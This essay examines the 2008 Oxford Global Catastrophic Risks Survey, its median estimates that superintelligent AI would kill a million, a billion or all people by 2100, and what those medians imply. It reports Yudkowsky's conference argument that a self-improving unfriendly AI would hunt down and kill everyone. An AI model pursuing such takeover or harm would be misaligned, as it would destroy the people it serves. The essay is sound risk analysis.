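# The 2008 Oxford Global Catastrophic Risks Survey and Its Estimates of Deaths from Superintelligent AI

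## The conference and why it ran a survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in the University of Oxford's philosophy faculty, held a four-day conference on disasters that could kill much or all of humanity. Participants filled in an informal survey, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) summarise in a five-page report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The survey asked for a best guess at the chance that each of eight causes would kill at least one million people, at least one billion people, or everyone, before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median answers were 10%, 5% and 5%. The report does not define the term, which usually means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field.

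Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the institute, and Anders Sandberg was a research fellow there. The conference ran from 17 to 20 July at Oxford's Saïd Business School, and non-speakers could register for £60, according to a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Ronald Bailey, who covered the event for the magazine *Reason*, wrote in "Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?" that Bostrom thought it might be the first conference to cover the whole range of global catastrophic risks. The opening evening included the launch of a book, also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom had edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković and which Oxford University Press had published two weeks earlier.

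The introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) makes the fullest case for studying these dangers together. Bostrom and Cirkovic address the objection that volcanic eruptions, epidemics, tyrannies and physics experiments gone wrong seem to have little in common by arguing that the causes overlap more than they appear to. A large asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere and change the climate, and in many disasters much of the harm comes from the breakdown of social order afterwards. The same errors of judgement also distort thinking about all of these risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic add that the risks have to be compared because attention is scarce and precautions cost money. People who look at one danger at a time may fixate on whichever has caught the public's imagination, or adopt a precaution against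 one risk that makes another worse.

The survey probably used the probability of a fixed death toll because comparing risks requires a common scale, though Sandberg and Bostrom give no reason for running it. In *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum praised the book's breadth but thought its most glaring methodological omission was expert elicitation, meaning structured ways of getting people to state probabilities. An informal conference questionnaire goes only a small way towards filling that gap.

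Sandberg had doubts about the exercise too. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, a blog post written four days after the conference closed, Sandberg (2008) reported that practically every disagreement depended on a probability of some kind. He also warned that simply having people estimate likelihoods invites cognitive biases, politics and a confusion of probability with concern. That confusion could have affected the AI figures, because a participant who thought the world was neglecting AI might have written down a high number partly to express that concern.

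### What the participants heard

The Future of Humanity Institute's (2008) programme listed 21 lectures. Four covered astronomy. David Morrison of NASA and the astronomer William Napier spoke on asteroids and comets, Arnon Dar on exploding stars, and Fred Adams on the far future of the universe. John Oxford drew lessons from the influenza pandemic of 1918, and Ali Nouri of Princeton discussed the misuse of biotechnology. Joseph Cirincione, president of the Ploughshares Fund, lectured on nuclear war, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman on nuclear terrorism. One lecture was on climate change and another on whether new particle experiments could do harm, and Peter Taylor spoke on insurance. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix spoke on molecular manufacturing, a prospective technique for building products atom by atom, which they expected to make powerful weapons cheap. Several other speakers discussed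 how people think about doom, including James Hughes, who spoke on the habits of mind that secular forecasts share with religious prophecy.

Some of these subjects have far more evidence behind them than others. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Morrison says that a telescope survey had already catalogued more than 80% of the most dangerous near-Earth asteroids. Taylor says that insurers could use computer models to estimate many extreme risks that they once could not, then sets out to explain why the same models should fall short for emerging threats such as biotechnology. Insurers were even less able to model AI.

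Only one of the 21 lectures was on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the fifty-minute lecture on the last morning. He had also spoken on the Friday about thinking scientifically about the end of the world. AI has a similar share of the book, with one of the thirteen chapters on particular risks. The Oxford Martin School's event page, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists conference topics ranging from supernovae to the insurance industry, but not AI.

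The organisers seem to have taken the danger seriously, although it had only a small place on the programme. Six years earlier, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, roughly by how probable he thought them. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets shut down. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Sandberg's post lists superintelligence among the top concerns about human survival at the conference, along with biological weapons, nanotechnological weapons and dangers nobody has yet thought of. In his closing dispatch for Reason, *The End of Humanity*, Bailey reported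 that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism conceded that neither could wipe out the species, while the talks on AI and nanotechnology described dangers that could.

So a participant who came to hear about comets or influenza may have had little more than one lecture on AI to go on. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say on which day people filled in the form, so some may have answered before that lecture on the Sunday. The survey's list of eight causes also does not follow the programme, since it omits asteroids and comets, the subject of two lectures.

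### What counts as a global catastrophe

Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition, and use it loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify, while one that kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, does, even if some region of the world escapes. They deliberately leave the threshold between these vague. Many past events exceed the higher figure, including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

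The survey used different thresholds from the book. Its lowest, one million deaths, is a tenth of the toll that the book counts as a clear global catastrophe, and it falls in the range that the editors left undefined. An AI disaster that killed two million people would therefore count towards the survey's 10% estimate, but the book's definition doesn't settle whether it would be a global catastrophe. The middle threshold, one billion deaths, is far higher than the toll of any disaster on the editors' historical list, and there is no record of such events from which to work out how often they happen.

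The top threshold, human extinction, is narrower than existential risk, a concept Bostrom introduced in his 2002 paper. He called a risk existential if its bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is therefore only one form of existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, described three others, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it and then permanently ruins its prospects. For example, a world government that permanently stopped all further progress might kill few people and still cause an existential catastrophe.

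The survey asked only about deaths. If a superintelligent AI took permanent control of the world and left most people alive, many would call that an existential catastrophe. It would not count toward the survey's 5% estimate for extinction, however, and might not even cause a million deaths. Comparing the survey with a later forecast therefore requires checking whether that forecast is about extinction or existential catastrophe.

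### Probabilities, medians and death tolls

The probability of some dangers can be estimated by counting past events. The editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, give the example of impacts that, over a long and good record, have come once in a thousand years on average with no trend or cycle. Absent other information, the chance of one next year is about 0.1%. No such record exists for a disaster that has never happened. The editors say there is no rigorous way to assign a probability even to a serious biological attack by terrorists within ten years, and that such estimates have to rest on plausible argument, analogy and judgement. They still think it a mistake to study only what can be measured, because that would leave out many of the largest risks.

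A probability in this second sense describes how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 5% expects it about as much as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty. The number makes sense even if facts that nobody has yet discovered already determine the outcome. Bostrom and Cirkovic give the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there. Before the first atomic test, some feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but in his 2002 paper Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time, because the people who had to decide did not know this.

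The drawback is that nobody can mark a single answer right or wrong. If AI has killed no one by 2100, that won't show that a person who said 5% was mistaken. When a forecaster makes hundreds of predictions, people can check whether the events they called 5% likely happened about one time in twenty. Nobody can build such a record for human extinction, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened.

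In a lecture on the last day, Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Sandberg argued that a very low estimate of a disaster's probability is reliable only if the calculation behind it is sound. Suppose that an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the original estimate. The lecture's example came from particle physics, but the same objection applies to anyone who answers a question about AI with a tiny fraction of a percent based on a single argument.

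The period also matters, and Sandberg stresses in his post how much depends on whether a question covers fifty years or all of time. The survey's questions ran to 2100, about 92 years. Spread evenly over that period, a 5% chance comes to roughly one in 1,800 each year. But an even spread is surely wrong for AI, since Sandberg describes superintelligence as a danger that had a low probability in 2008 and was likely to grow.

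Sandberg and Bostrom report the answers mainly as medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, or the average of the two middle ones if their number is even. If five people put a chance at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5% and the average is 23.6%. If the last person said 30% instead of 90%, the average would fall to 11.6% but the median would stay the same. This makes the median a sensible choice for a small informal survey, where one extreme answer could greatly change the average. But the median doesn't show how much people disagree, since five people who all said 5% would produce the same median.

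Each figure in the survey is an exceedance probability, the chance that the death toll reaches or passes a given level. If engineers put the chance of a river rising at least one metre next year at 10%, and at least three metres at 2%, the 10% includes the 2%, because every three-metre flood is also a one-metre flood. The chance of a rise of at least one metre but less than three is therefore 8%. The three questions about AI overlap in the same way. A disaster that killed everyone would also have killed at least a million people and at least a billion, so it counts in all three answers, and adding 10%, 5% and 5% together would count it three times. For the same reason, a consistent respondent's probabilities never increase as the death toll rises.

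## The questions and the median answers

The report was the Future of Humanity Institute's first, and most of its substance is in one table. Sandberg and Bostrom list the causes in descending order of the median estimated probability of extinction. The second column gives the death toll each row refers to.

| Cause | Deaths counted | One million or more | One billion or more | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
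| Molecular nanotech weapons | Number killed | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | Total killed | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wars of every kind, civil wars included | Total killed | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemics | Number killed, single biggest event | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | Total killed | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotech accidents | Number killed, single biggest event | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
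| Natural pandemics | Number killed, single biggest event | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | Total killed | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | n/a | n/a | n/a | 19% |

AI's rank among the eight risks depends on the death toll. At one million deaths it is seventh, and only a nanotech accident has a lower median. At one billion it ties with natural pandemics for fifth, well behind wars. At extinction it ties with nanotech weapons for first, because its median only halves between one million deaths and extinction, while the medians for all the other risks fall further. Natural pandemics drop from second to seventh over the same range. AI's lead over wars at extinction, 5% against 4%, is probably too small to mean much, since a few different answers might have reversed it.

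The 19% in the last row seems to come from a separate question about extinction from any cause, including causes not on the list. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, calculates that 19% over 92 years is about 0.23% a year if the risk stays constant.

### What each row counts

Participants did not estimate the same quantity for every risk. For AI, wars, nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism, they estimated the total killed in all events before 2100. For both kinds of pandemic and for nanotech accidents, they estimated the number killed in the single biggest event. The label for nanotech weapons seems to mean a total, though it does not use that word.

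The survey asked about the total killed by superintelligent AI, but only about the number killed in the single biggest pandemic. Five AI disasters that each killed 300,000 people before 2100 would count towards AI's 10% estimate for at least one million deaths, because together they would kill 1.5 million, but five natural pandemics of the same size would not count towards the 60% for natural pandemics. Even with this broader question, AI had one of the lowest estimates for at least one million deaths. A consistent respondent would have given the same figure or a lower one if asked about the single biggest AI disaster.

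How much the difference in wording matters depends on how death tolls vary. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg writes that many kinds of disaster have a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. For example, disasters ten times as deadly might happen a fifth as often. For every five that killed 100,000 people, there would then be one that killed a million, twice as many as the other five together. The biggest disaster would make up most of the total, so the two wordings would give similar answers. Sandberg thinks that wars could follow this pattern up to the whole human population, but that earthquakes probably could not, because they are local. Nobody knows whether deaths from superintelligent AI would follow it. For extinction, the wording makes almost no difference, since a toll of everyone alive would almost have to come from one disaster.

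The AI row covers only superintelligent AI, so it leaves out deaths caused by less capable systems. If a military killed a million civilians because its ordinary targeting software misidentified them as soldiers, those deaths would count under wars. If a terrorist used an ordinary AI program to help design a virus, the victims would count under engineered pandemics. Much of what people now call AI risk would fall into other rows, or into none.

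The meaning of "killed by" is also unclear. If a government ordered a superintelligent AI to win a war, or an AI acting on its own released an engineered virus, the deaths could belong in the AI row, in the row for wars or pandemics, or in both. Sandberg and Bostrom give no rule for deciding. Covid-19 is similarly hard to classify. It killed more than a million people in its first year, but whether it counts as a natural or an engineered pandemic depends on the disputed origin of the virus.

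The survey did not ask how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100. Each AI median therefore combines judgements about whether anyone will build such a system and what it would do. Someone who gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it did, would put extinction at 5%. Someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone would give the same answer, despite thinking the technology much more dangerous.

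Separate questions would have revealed this disagreement, but combining their median answers can be misleading. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox warn that combining a group's median probability that superintelligence arrives with its median probability of extinction if it does can give a figure substantially different from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence. Suppose three people put the chance of arrival at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of extinction given arrival at 1%, 20% and 50%. Their estimates of extinction by AI are 0.9%, 10% and 5%, with a median of 5%. Multiplying the medians of their answers, 50% and 20%, gives 10%. The survey's 5% avoids this problem because participants estimated extinction by AI directly.

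Some rows overlap. The 4% median for extinction through war includes nuclear war, which has its own median of 1%. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the participants' median estimate for non-nuclear wars, because the difference between two medians isn't generally the median of the differences. At the lower death tolls, subtraction would fail even for a single respondent, since nuclear and non-nuclear wars could each kill a million people in the same century.

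The questions about nanotech weapons and wars also overlap, though less obviously. The median estimate of extinction risk is higher for nanotech weapons than for all wars combined. This could not have happened if everyone had answered both questions consistently and assumed that such weapons would kill only in wars. Some respondents may have been thinking of terrorists, or of a government using the weapons on its own people. Others may not have compared their answers. The medians leave out non-responses, so different people skipping different questions could also explain the result.

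None of the eight labels includes a date, which has caused some confusion. Aird quotes an appendix in which Beard, Rowe and Fox say the survey gave no time frame for its predictions. Aird thinks they are wrong, though he isn't certain. The evidence supports him, since Sandberg and Bostrom introduce the whole survey as covering disasters before 2100.

### What the report leaves unpublished

The report's appendix plots each individual answer as a grey dot, with a bar at the median. Sandberg and Bostrom shifted the dots slightly to keep identical answers from overlapping, since people who guess at probabilities often choose the same round numbers. The plots show how much the respondents disagreed, which the medians alone do not.

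Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents, the mean answer or the range for any question, so readers can judge how far people disagreed only from the plots. They also do not publish the raw answers, so readers cannot check whether the people who gave AI a high chance of causing extinction also gave high numbers for everything else.

The questionnaire is missing too, so the exact questions are unknown. The labels in the main table are short, and participants may have seen fuller descriptions. The lowest toll is "At least 1 million dead" in that table but ">1 million dead" in the appendix, so at least one of the two headings isn't an exact copy of the form. The appendix also lists the causes in a different order, beginning with nuclear terrorism and ending with wars. That may have been the order on the form, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not say. Oxford's research archive lists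 the report as "Reviewed (other)", with no explanation of who reviewed it or how.

### Risks that respondents added

Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend the eight causes to cover all the biggest risks, and they invited respondents to add others. Several people named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, ecological or resource crises, and "other risks", some specific and some unknowable. Further suggestions were:

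- asteroid and comet impacts
- bad crisis management
- high-tech attacks by a weaker enemy on societies that depend on fragile computer systems
- contamination that space probes bring back to Earth
- electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy that can destroy electronics
- genocide and other mass killing by governments
- risks from physics research
- declining quality assurance, which Sandberg and Bostrom do not explain

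They publish no probabilities for these risks. A totalitarian world government would have fitted badly into a table that counts only deaths.

Some of the additions are surprising given Sandberg's account of the conference. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, he wrote that nobody took physics disasters seriously and that climate change was far "milder" than most of the disasters under discussion. Yet physics research appears among the additions, and several people named climate. Perhaps some respondents wrote opinions on the form that few people voiced in the debates. Respondents may also have listed risks they considered significant without thinking them likely.

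The entries for unknowable threats match one of Sandberg's own concerns. Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, which he calls the Great Silence. If disasters are the reason, he argues, they must be very big and hard to predict, even for a civilisation that knows or suspects they exist. This gives some reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but only if disasters are the explanation, and it may instead be that life, or intelligent life, is rare.

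### Advice to policymakers

The form also asked respondents what they would recommend to policymakers. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. They also suggested reducing stocks of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, and making weapons harder to launch by accident.

On biotechnology, respondents discussed global laws with enforcement, or even a world body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. This body would study catastrophic risks and act on them. Respondents were also very interested in defences against the misuse of biotechnology and in unbiased systems for detecting dangers early, from asteroids to groups with weapons of mass destruction. Many of the same people attended a policy workshop in Oxford on 21 July, the day after the conference ended,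 where international oversight also came up. *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a Future of Humanity Institute report on the workshop, includes a proposal for an international process to assess new biotechnologies that could make biological weapons easier to design and produce.

Respondents also gave more general advice. They recommended raising awareness, doing more research on cyber security, changing patterns of energy use, making society more resilient, and preparing for categories of disaster instead of one type at a time. In his post, Sandberg favours this broad preparation because a society that could withstand a breakdown of order would be safer from many kinds of disaster.

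Some respondents also recommended refuges. Sandberg describes these as underground shelters where people could live in isolation for long periods, with the equipment to rebuild afterwards. He thought they might greatly improve the species' chances of survival but would be hard to justify politically, since their costs would be obvious and they would do nothing visibly useful most of the time. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a market in refuge places, which would also show how worried people were. Sandberg wondered whether it might be better to keep remote nomadic peoples self-sufficient. Either approach could help after a pandemic or a nuclear war, but would probably help much less against a superintelligent AI that meant to kill everyone, because the AI could search for survivors.

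Respondents were divided on AI, as they were on nanotechnology and technologies for enhancing human thinking. Some proposed that policymakers avoid funding these technologies. Others wanted deliberate crash programmes of fast, intensive development to make sure that the technologies ended up in the right hands, that people understood the risks, and that the technologies could help against other catastrophes.

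The two groups need not have disagreed about the size of the danger, since someone who put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% could have supported either policy. The choice between the policies depends on whether withholding money would stop the technology or leave it to somebody else. If others would build superintelligent AI anyway, a government that refused to fund it would lose influence over how they did so. If the technology depended on government money, a crash programme would bring the danger closer and leave less time to prepare. Sandberg argued in his post that there was still time to devise safeguards for AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology, which either side could have used to support its position. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many respondents took each position, or whose hands would be the right ones.

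## What the answers imply about how deadly an AI disaster would be

A person who gave all three median answers for superintelligent AI would put the probability of at least a million deaths before 2100 at 10%, at least a billion deaths at 5%, and extinction at 5%. Each figure includes every worse outcome, so subtracting one from another gives the probability of each range of deaths. This person would assign 5% to a toll between one million and one billion, 0% to a toll of a billion or more that leaves survivors, and 5% to extinction. The remaining 90% covers futures in which superintelligent AI kills fewer than a million people, including those in which nobody builds it.

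Taken literally, the answers imply that this person thinks an AI disaster might kill 900 million people, or all of humanity, but could not kill three billion and leave survivors. For every other cause on the form, subtracting the extinction estimate from the estimate for at least a billion deaths leaves some probability of a disaster in that range. Nanotech weapons have a 5% chance of killing at least a billion people without causing extinction, and a 5% chance of causing extinction. The corresponding figures are 26% and 4% for wars, and 8% and 2% for engineered pandemics. Sandberg and Bostrom do not publish these differences or comment on the AI row.

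### How often a disaster would end in extinction

A second way to compare the causes is by the chance of extinction given that at least a million people die. Every extinction kills at least a million people, so a respondent's estimate of this chance is their answer for extinction divided by their answer for at least a million deaths. Each percentage in this table is one published median divided by another. For AI, that is 5% ÷ 10%, or 50%.

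| Cause | A billion deaths, given a million | Extinction, given a billion deaths | Extinction, given a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Nanotech accidents | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 33% | 20% | 7% |
| Wars of every kind | 31% | 13% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |
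| Natural pandemics | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |

On these figures, AI was one of the causes least likely to kill a million people, but by far the most likely to kill everyone if it did. The median estimate for killing a million people was 15% for nuclear terrorism and 10% for AI, yet the median for extinction was about 170 times lower for nuclear terrorism. Nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and nanotech weapons all have at least a one-in-three chance of going from a million deaths to a billion, which is not far from AI's 50%. AI differs most from these causes in the step from a billion deaths to extinction. The medians imply that every AI disaster that kills a billion people goes on to kill everyone, compared with only a tenth of the nuclear wars that kill that many.

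Dividing one answer by the other also removes the chance that superintelligent AI arrives by 2100, because that chance is a factor in both. A respondent who thought arrival was 50% likely and that, if it happened, at least a million deaths were 20% likely and extinction 10% likely would answer 10% and 5%. A respondent who thought arrival was only 10% likely, but that it would certainly kill at least a million people and had a 50% chance of causing extinction, would give the same answers. Both think a disaster that kills at least a million people has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

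The share still depends on how many smaller disasters a category includes. The share for wars is only 4%, partly because wars that kill a million people are so common that the median respondent thought another was almost certain. The share for AI is biased upward because the question left out disasters that less capable systems might cause. If the survey had asked about AI of any kind, and this had raised the median for a million deaths from 10% to 20% without changing the median for extinction, the share would have fallen from 50% to 25%, even though respondents would have been no less worried about superintelligence.

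Seth Baum made a more general form of this point in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He was replying to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, in which Beard, Rowe and Fox compare ten methods of estimating such probabilities and leave severity aside. They observe that if the severity of every threat were fixed at extinction, a researcher would need to know only its probability. Baum answers that severity is already part of the probability. Whatever minimum severity a researcher chooses for an existential catastrophe, its probability is the chance that a disaster starts multiplied by the chance that it reaches that minimum. Estimating the second chance requires judging how the possible death tolls are distributed and how well the survivors would cope.

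The survey's 5% median for extinction from superintelligent AI can be split into a 10% chance that AI kills at least a million people and a 50% chance that such a disaster kills everyone. The million-death threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If it were a thousand, the first number would be as high or higher and the second as low or lower, but their product would still be 5%. The 50% can therefore be read as the chance that an AI disaster would kill everyone only if "disaster" means at least a million deaths.

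The survey avoids one problem that Baum's approach raises, because its thresholds of a million deaths, a billion deaths and human extinction are exact. Beard, Rowe and Fox set their own minimum at the collapse of civilisation, and nobody knows how many deaths that would take, so an estimate has to allow for uncertainty about the threshold as well as the death toll. *Existential Risk Assessment*, their 2020 reply to Baum, broadly agrees with him but raises concerns about terms such as "existential catastrophe", which can carry a value judgement as well as a description, whereas a count of deaths does not.

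Baum adds that a number is useful mainly when it would change a decision. The distribution of deaths could change decisions about the refuges that some respondents recommended, since a refuge won't help in a disaster that always ends up killing everyone.

### Medians do not subtract

All of this arithmetic treats the medians as if one person had given them, but the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Three invented respondents are enough to produce the medians in the AI row.

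| Respondent | One million or more | One billion or more | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 17% | 12% | 5% |

Only A gives a billion deaths and extinction the same probability. B thinks a billion deaths are ten times as likely as extinction, and C thinks they are three times as likely. Subtracting the median probability of extinction from the median probability of a billion deaths gives a gap of 0. The three people's own gaps are 0, 0.9 and 20 percentage points, with a median of 0.9 and a mean of about 7.

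Means subtract correctly, since the average of the gaps always equals the gap between the averages. But C supplies nearly all of the 7 points, and this sensitivity to one answer is why medians are attractive for a small group. Dividing medians can mislead just as subtracting them can. The chance of extinction given a million deaths is 50% for A, 5% for B and 25% for C, so the median chance is 25%, half the figure from dividing the medians. AI's lead over natural pandemics, 50% against 0.08%, is probably too large to be an accident of this kind, but its lead over nanotech weapons, 50% against 20%, could be.

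If no respondent rated extinction more likely than a billion deaths, which would be inconsistent, the equal medians imply only that at least one person gave both the same probability. For example, if eleven people answered both questions, the median is the sixth answer in order, so at least six people put a billion deaths at 5% or lower. If all six thought extinction less likely than a billion deaths, six of the eleven extinction answers would be below 5%, and the median would be too. The median for extinction is exactly 5%, so at least one of the six must have given 5% for both.

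The proof works for any odd number of respondents. With an even number, a similar argument shows that at least two people saw no gap. Neither argument can establish a higher minimum. If one of the eleven answered 5% to both questions, five answered 1% and 0.1%, and five answered 30% and 10%, both medians would be 5% although ten people saw a large gap. Both would also be 5% if all eleven had answered 5% to both questions.

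The gap between the AI medians for a million and a billion deaths is equally weak evidence. Because the medians differ, at least one respondent must have given different probabilities for the two outcomes, but one is enough to produce the gap. For example, if three respondents answered 2% and 2%, 10% and 5%, and 40% and 40%, the medians would be 10% and 5%.

If different people answered the two questions, the equal medians don't show that even one person thought a billion deaths and extinction equally likely. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers and warn that some may have meant a probability of zero. Suppose three people give a billion deaths probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%. The first thinks extinction is impossible and leaves that answer blank, and the others give it 4% and 6%. The median is 5% for both questions, although all three people thought extinction less likely than a billion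 deaths.

### Yudkowsky's argument that nobody would survive

A respondent could also have deliberately given the same figure for a billion deaths and for extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to do so in his lecture on the last morning of the conference. In the abstract that the Future of Humanity Institute circulated, he wrote that intelligence made human civilisation possible, and that people may overlook its power to do good and harm because it is hard to analyse.

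Ronald Bailey reported Yudkowsky's argument in a dispatch for Reason. Yudkowsky began with a diagram of all possible minds, on which human minds were a small dot, and said that two AIs could differ from each other far more than people differ from chimpanzees. He argued that human brains are slow and hard to reprogram, whereas an AI might run a million times faster, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and could read and rewrite its own program. Almost any AI would want to improve itself, because greater capability would help it reach its goals, whatever they are. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", in which the AI rapidly became far more capable than the people who built it.

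Yudkowsky then named three features that set superintelligent AI apart from other global risks. There would be no final battle, because an unfriendly AI would simply kill humanity off. There would be nowhere to hide, because it could find people wherever they went. There would be no learning curve, because people would get only one chance to build a friendly AI.

Each claim rules out some death tolls short of extinction. Wars often end because one side surrenders or both tire of fighting, but an AI that won at once would leave no time for either. Pandemics and nuclear wars spare people in remote places, but an AI that searched for those people would not. Engineers usually learn from a new technology's small accidents before a large one happens, but Yudkowsky thought the first serious failure with a superintelligent AI would also be the last.

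Someone who accepted all three claims would give the same figure at every death toll, such as 5%, 5% and 5%. But the median for a million deaths is double the other two, which fits someone who splits the probability evenly between Yudkowsky's disaster and one that humanity survives. The participants may have imagined a superintelligent system following a government's orders in a war, or people shutting one down after it had killed millions, but nobody knows what they had in mind.

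The medians also don't suggest that the group accepted the rest of Yudkowsky's lecture. He thought AI was essentially inevitable, since nobody could control the spread of computers, and that existing machines were already powerful enough to run one. He considered making an AI friendly a hard, unsolved problem that money or regulation would not easily fix. He recommended mathematical research on it, a suggestion Bailey called "somewhat self-serving". The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed a different response, an agreement never to build an AI. Someone who believed all of Yudkowsky's claims would be unlikely to put the chance of extinction as low as 5%, unless they expected AI to arrive after 2100 or researchers to solve the problem in time. But a respondent could doubt that superintelligence would arrive this century and still agree that it would leave no survivors if it went wrong.

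The claim about survivors can be disputed. Fast thinking does not by itself provide factories, weapons or robots, and an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep some alive. It might also reach its goal, or lose control of its equipment, before everyone was dead. A respondent who took these possibilities seriously would give extinction a somewhat lower probability than a billion deaths. The size of the difference depends on whether the AI would first become able to do without people, a premise on which the lecture's argument depends.

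### Extrapolating to extinction

Robin Hanson lectured on death tolls at the same conference. In his abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute, he writes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the chance of a disaster that deadly by the same factor. This is one form of the fat tail that Sandberg described. Hanson concludes that most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes comes from extreme events that kill most people on Earth.

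The AI row looks less strange under a power law, because the survey's thresholds are unevenly spaced. A billion deaths is three tenfold steps above a million, but extinction is less than one step further, since about 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008. AI's median halves over the first three steps, so each step cuts it by about a fifth. One more step, to ten billion deaths, would bring it to about 4%, close to the actual median of 5% for extinction. A respondent could therefore have arrived at something like the AI row by continuing a smooth curve, without any special belief about extinction.

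The same calculation gives about 7% for extinction by nuclear war and 2% for extinction by natural pandemic, but the survey medians were 1% and 0.05%. For the two kinds of nanotech disaster, as for AI, the calculated figures are fairly close to the medians, at 7% against 5% for weapons and 0.6% against 0.5% for accidents. Respondents therefore seem to have expected something to stop nuclear wars and natural pandemics before they killed everyone, and to have been much less confident that anything would stop an AI or nanotech disaster.

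Hanson's abstract gives a plausible reason for the limit. If people differed little in their ability to withstand a disaster, one slightly worse than a disaster that kills most of humanity would kill everyone. If they differ a lot, some will survive, and he suggests creating refuges to increase the variation. Natural immunity and remote islands already provide some. Yudkowsky's claim that there would be nowhere to hide implies that such differences would not help against a superintelligent AI.

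This extrapolation is only a rough check. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe how researchers use the record of small disasters to estimate the chance of large ones. For example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, while Bagus assumed an exponential curve, which falls faster, for influenza. Both assume that the largest events follow the same pattern as the smaller ones. For superintelligent AI, there are no smaller events to extrapolate from. The medians for a million and a billion deaths are also guesses, so a curve through them can show whether the guesses are consistent with each other but not whether they are right.

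### Round numbers

The tie between a billion deaths and extinction may also come from rounding. Half of the 24 medians for the eight causes are 1%, 5% or 10%. Someone who thought a billion deaths about 6% likely and extinction about 4% might have written 5% for both. Ties are also more likely at low numbers. Someone who wrote 10% for a billion deaths can show that extinction is less likely by writing 5%, but someone who wrote 5% may have to drop to 2% or 1%, which can seem too large a change.

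Rounding could also affect the comparison between causes. Suppose that people answering about AI chose the nearest of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%. An answer of 5% could then stand for anything from 3% to 7.5%, and 10% for anything from 7.5% to 12.5%. The chance that an AI disaster would cause extinction, given that it killed at least a million people, would be somewhere between 24% and 100%. For nanotech weapons, if the choices near 25% were 20% and 30%, the range would be 11% to 33%. These ranges overlap, so rounding might explain why the figure for AI was higher than the one for nanotech weapons. It is very unlikely to explain why AI's figure was higher than those for nuclear terrorism and natural pandemics, because their extinction medians are a hundredth of AI's or less.

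Other extinction medians in the survey are some evidence against this explanation. They are 4% for wars, 2% for engineered pandemics, and small fractions of a percent for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism. At least some respondents were therefore willing to use finer numbers, and could have written 3% or 4% for AI.

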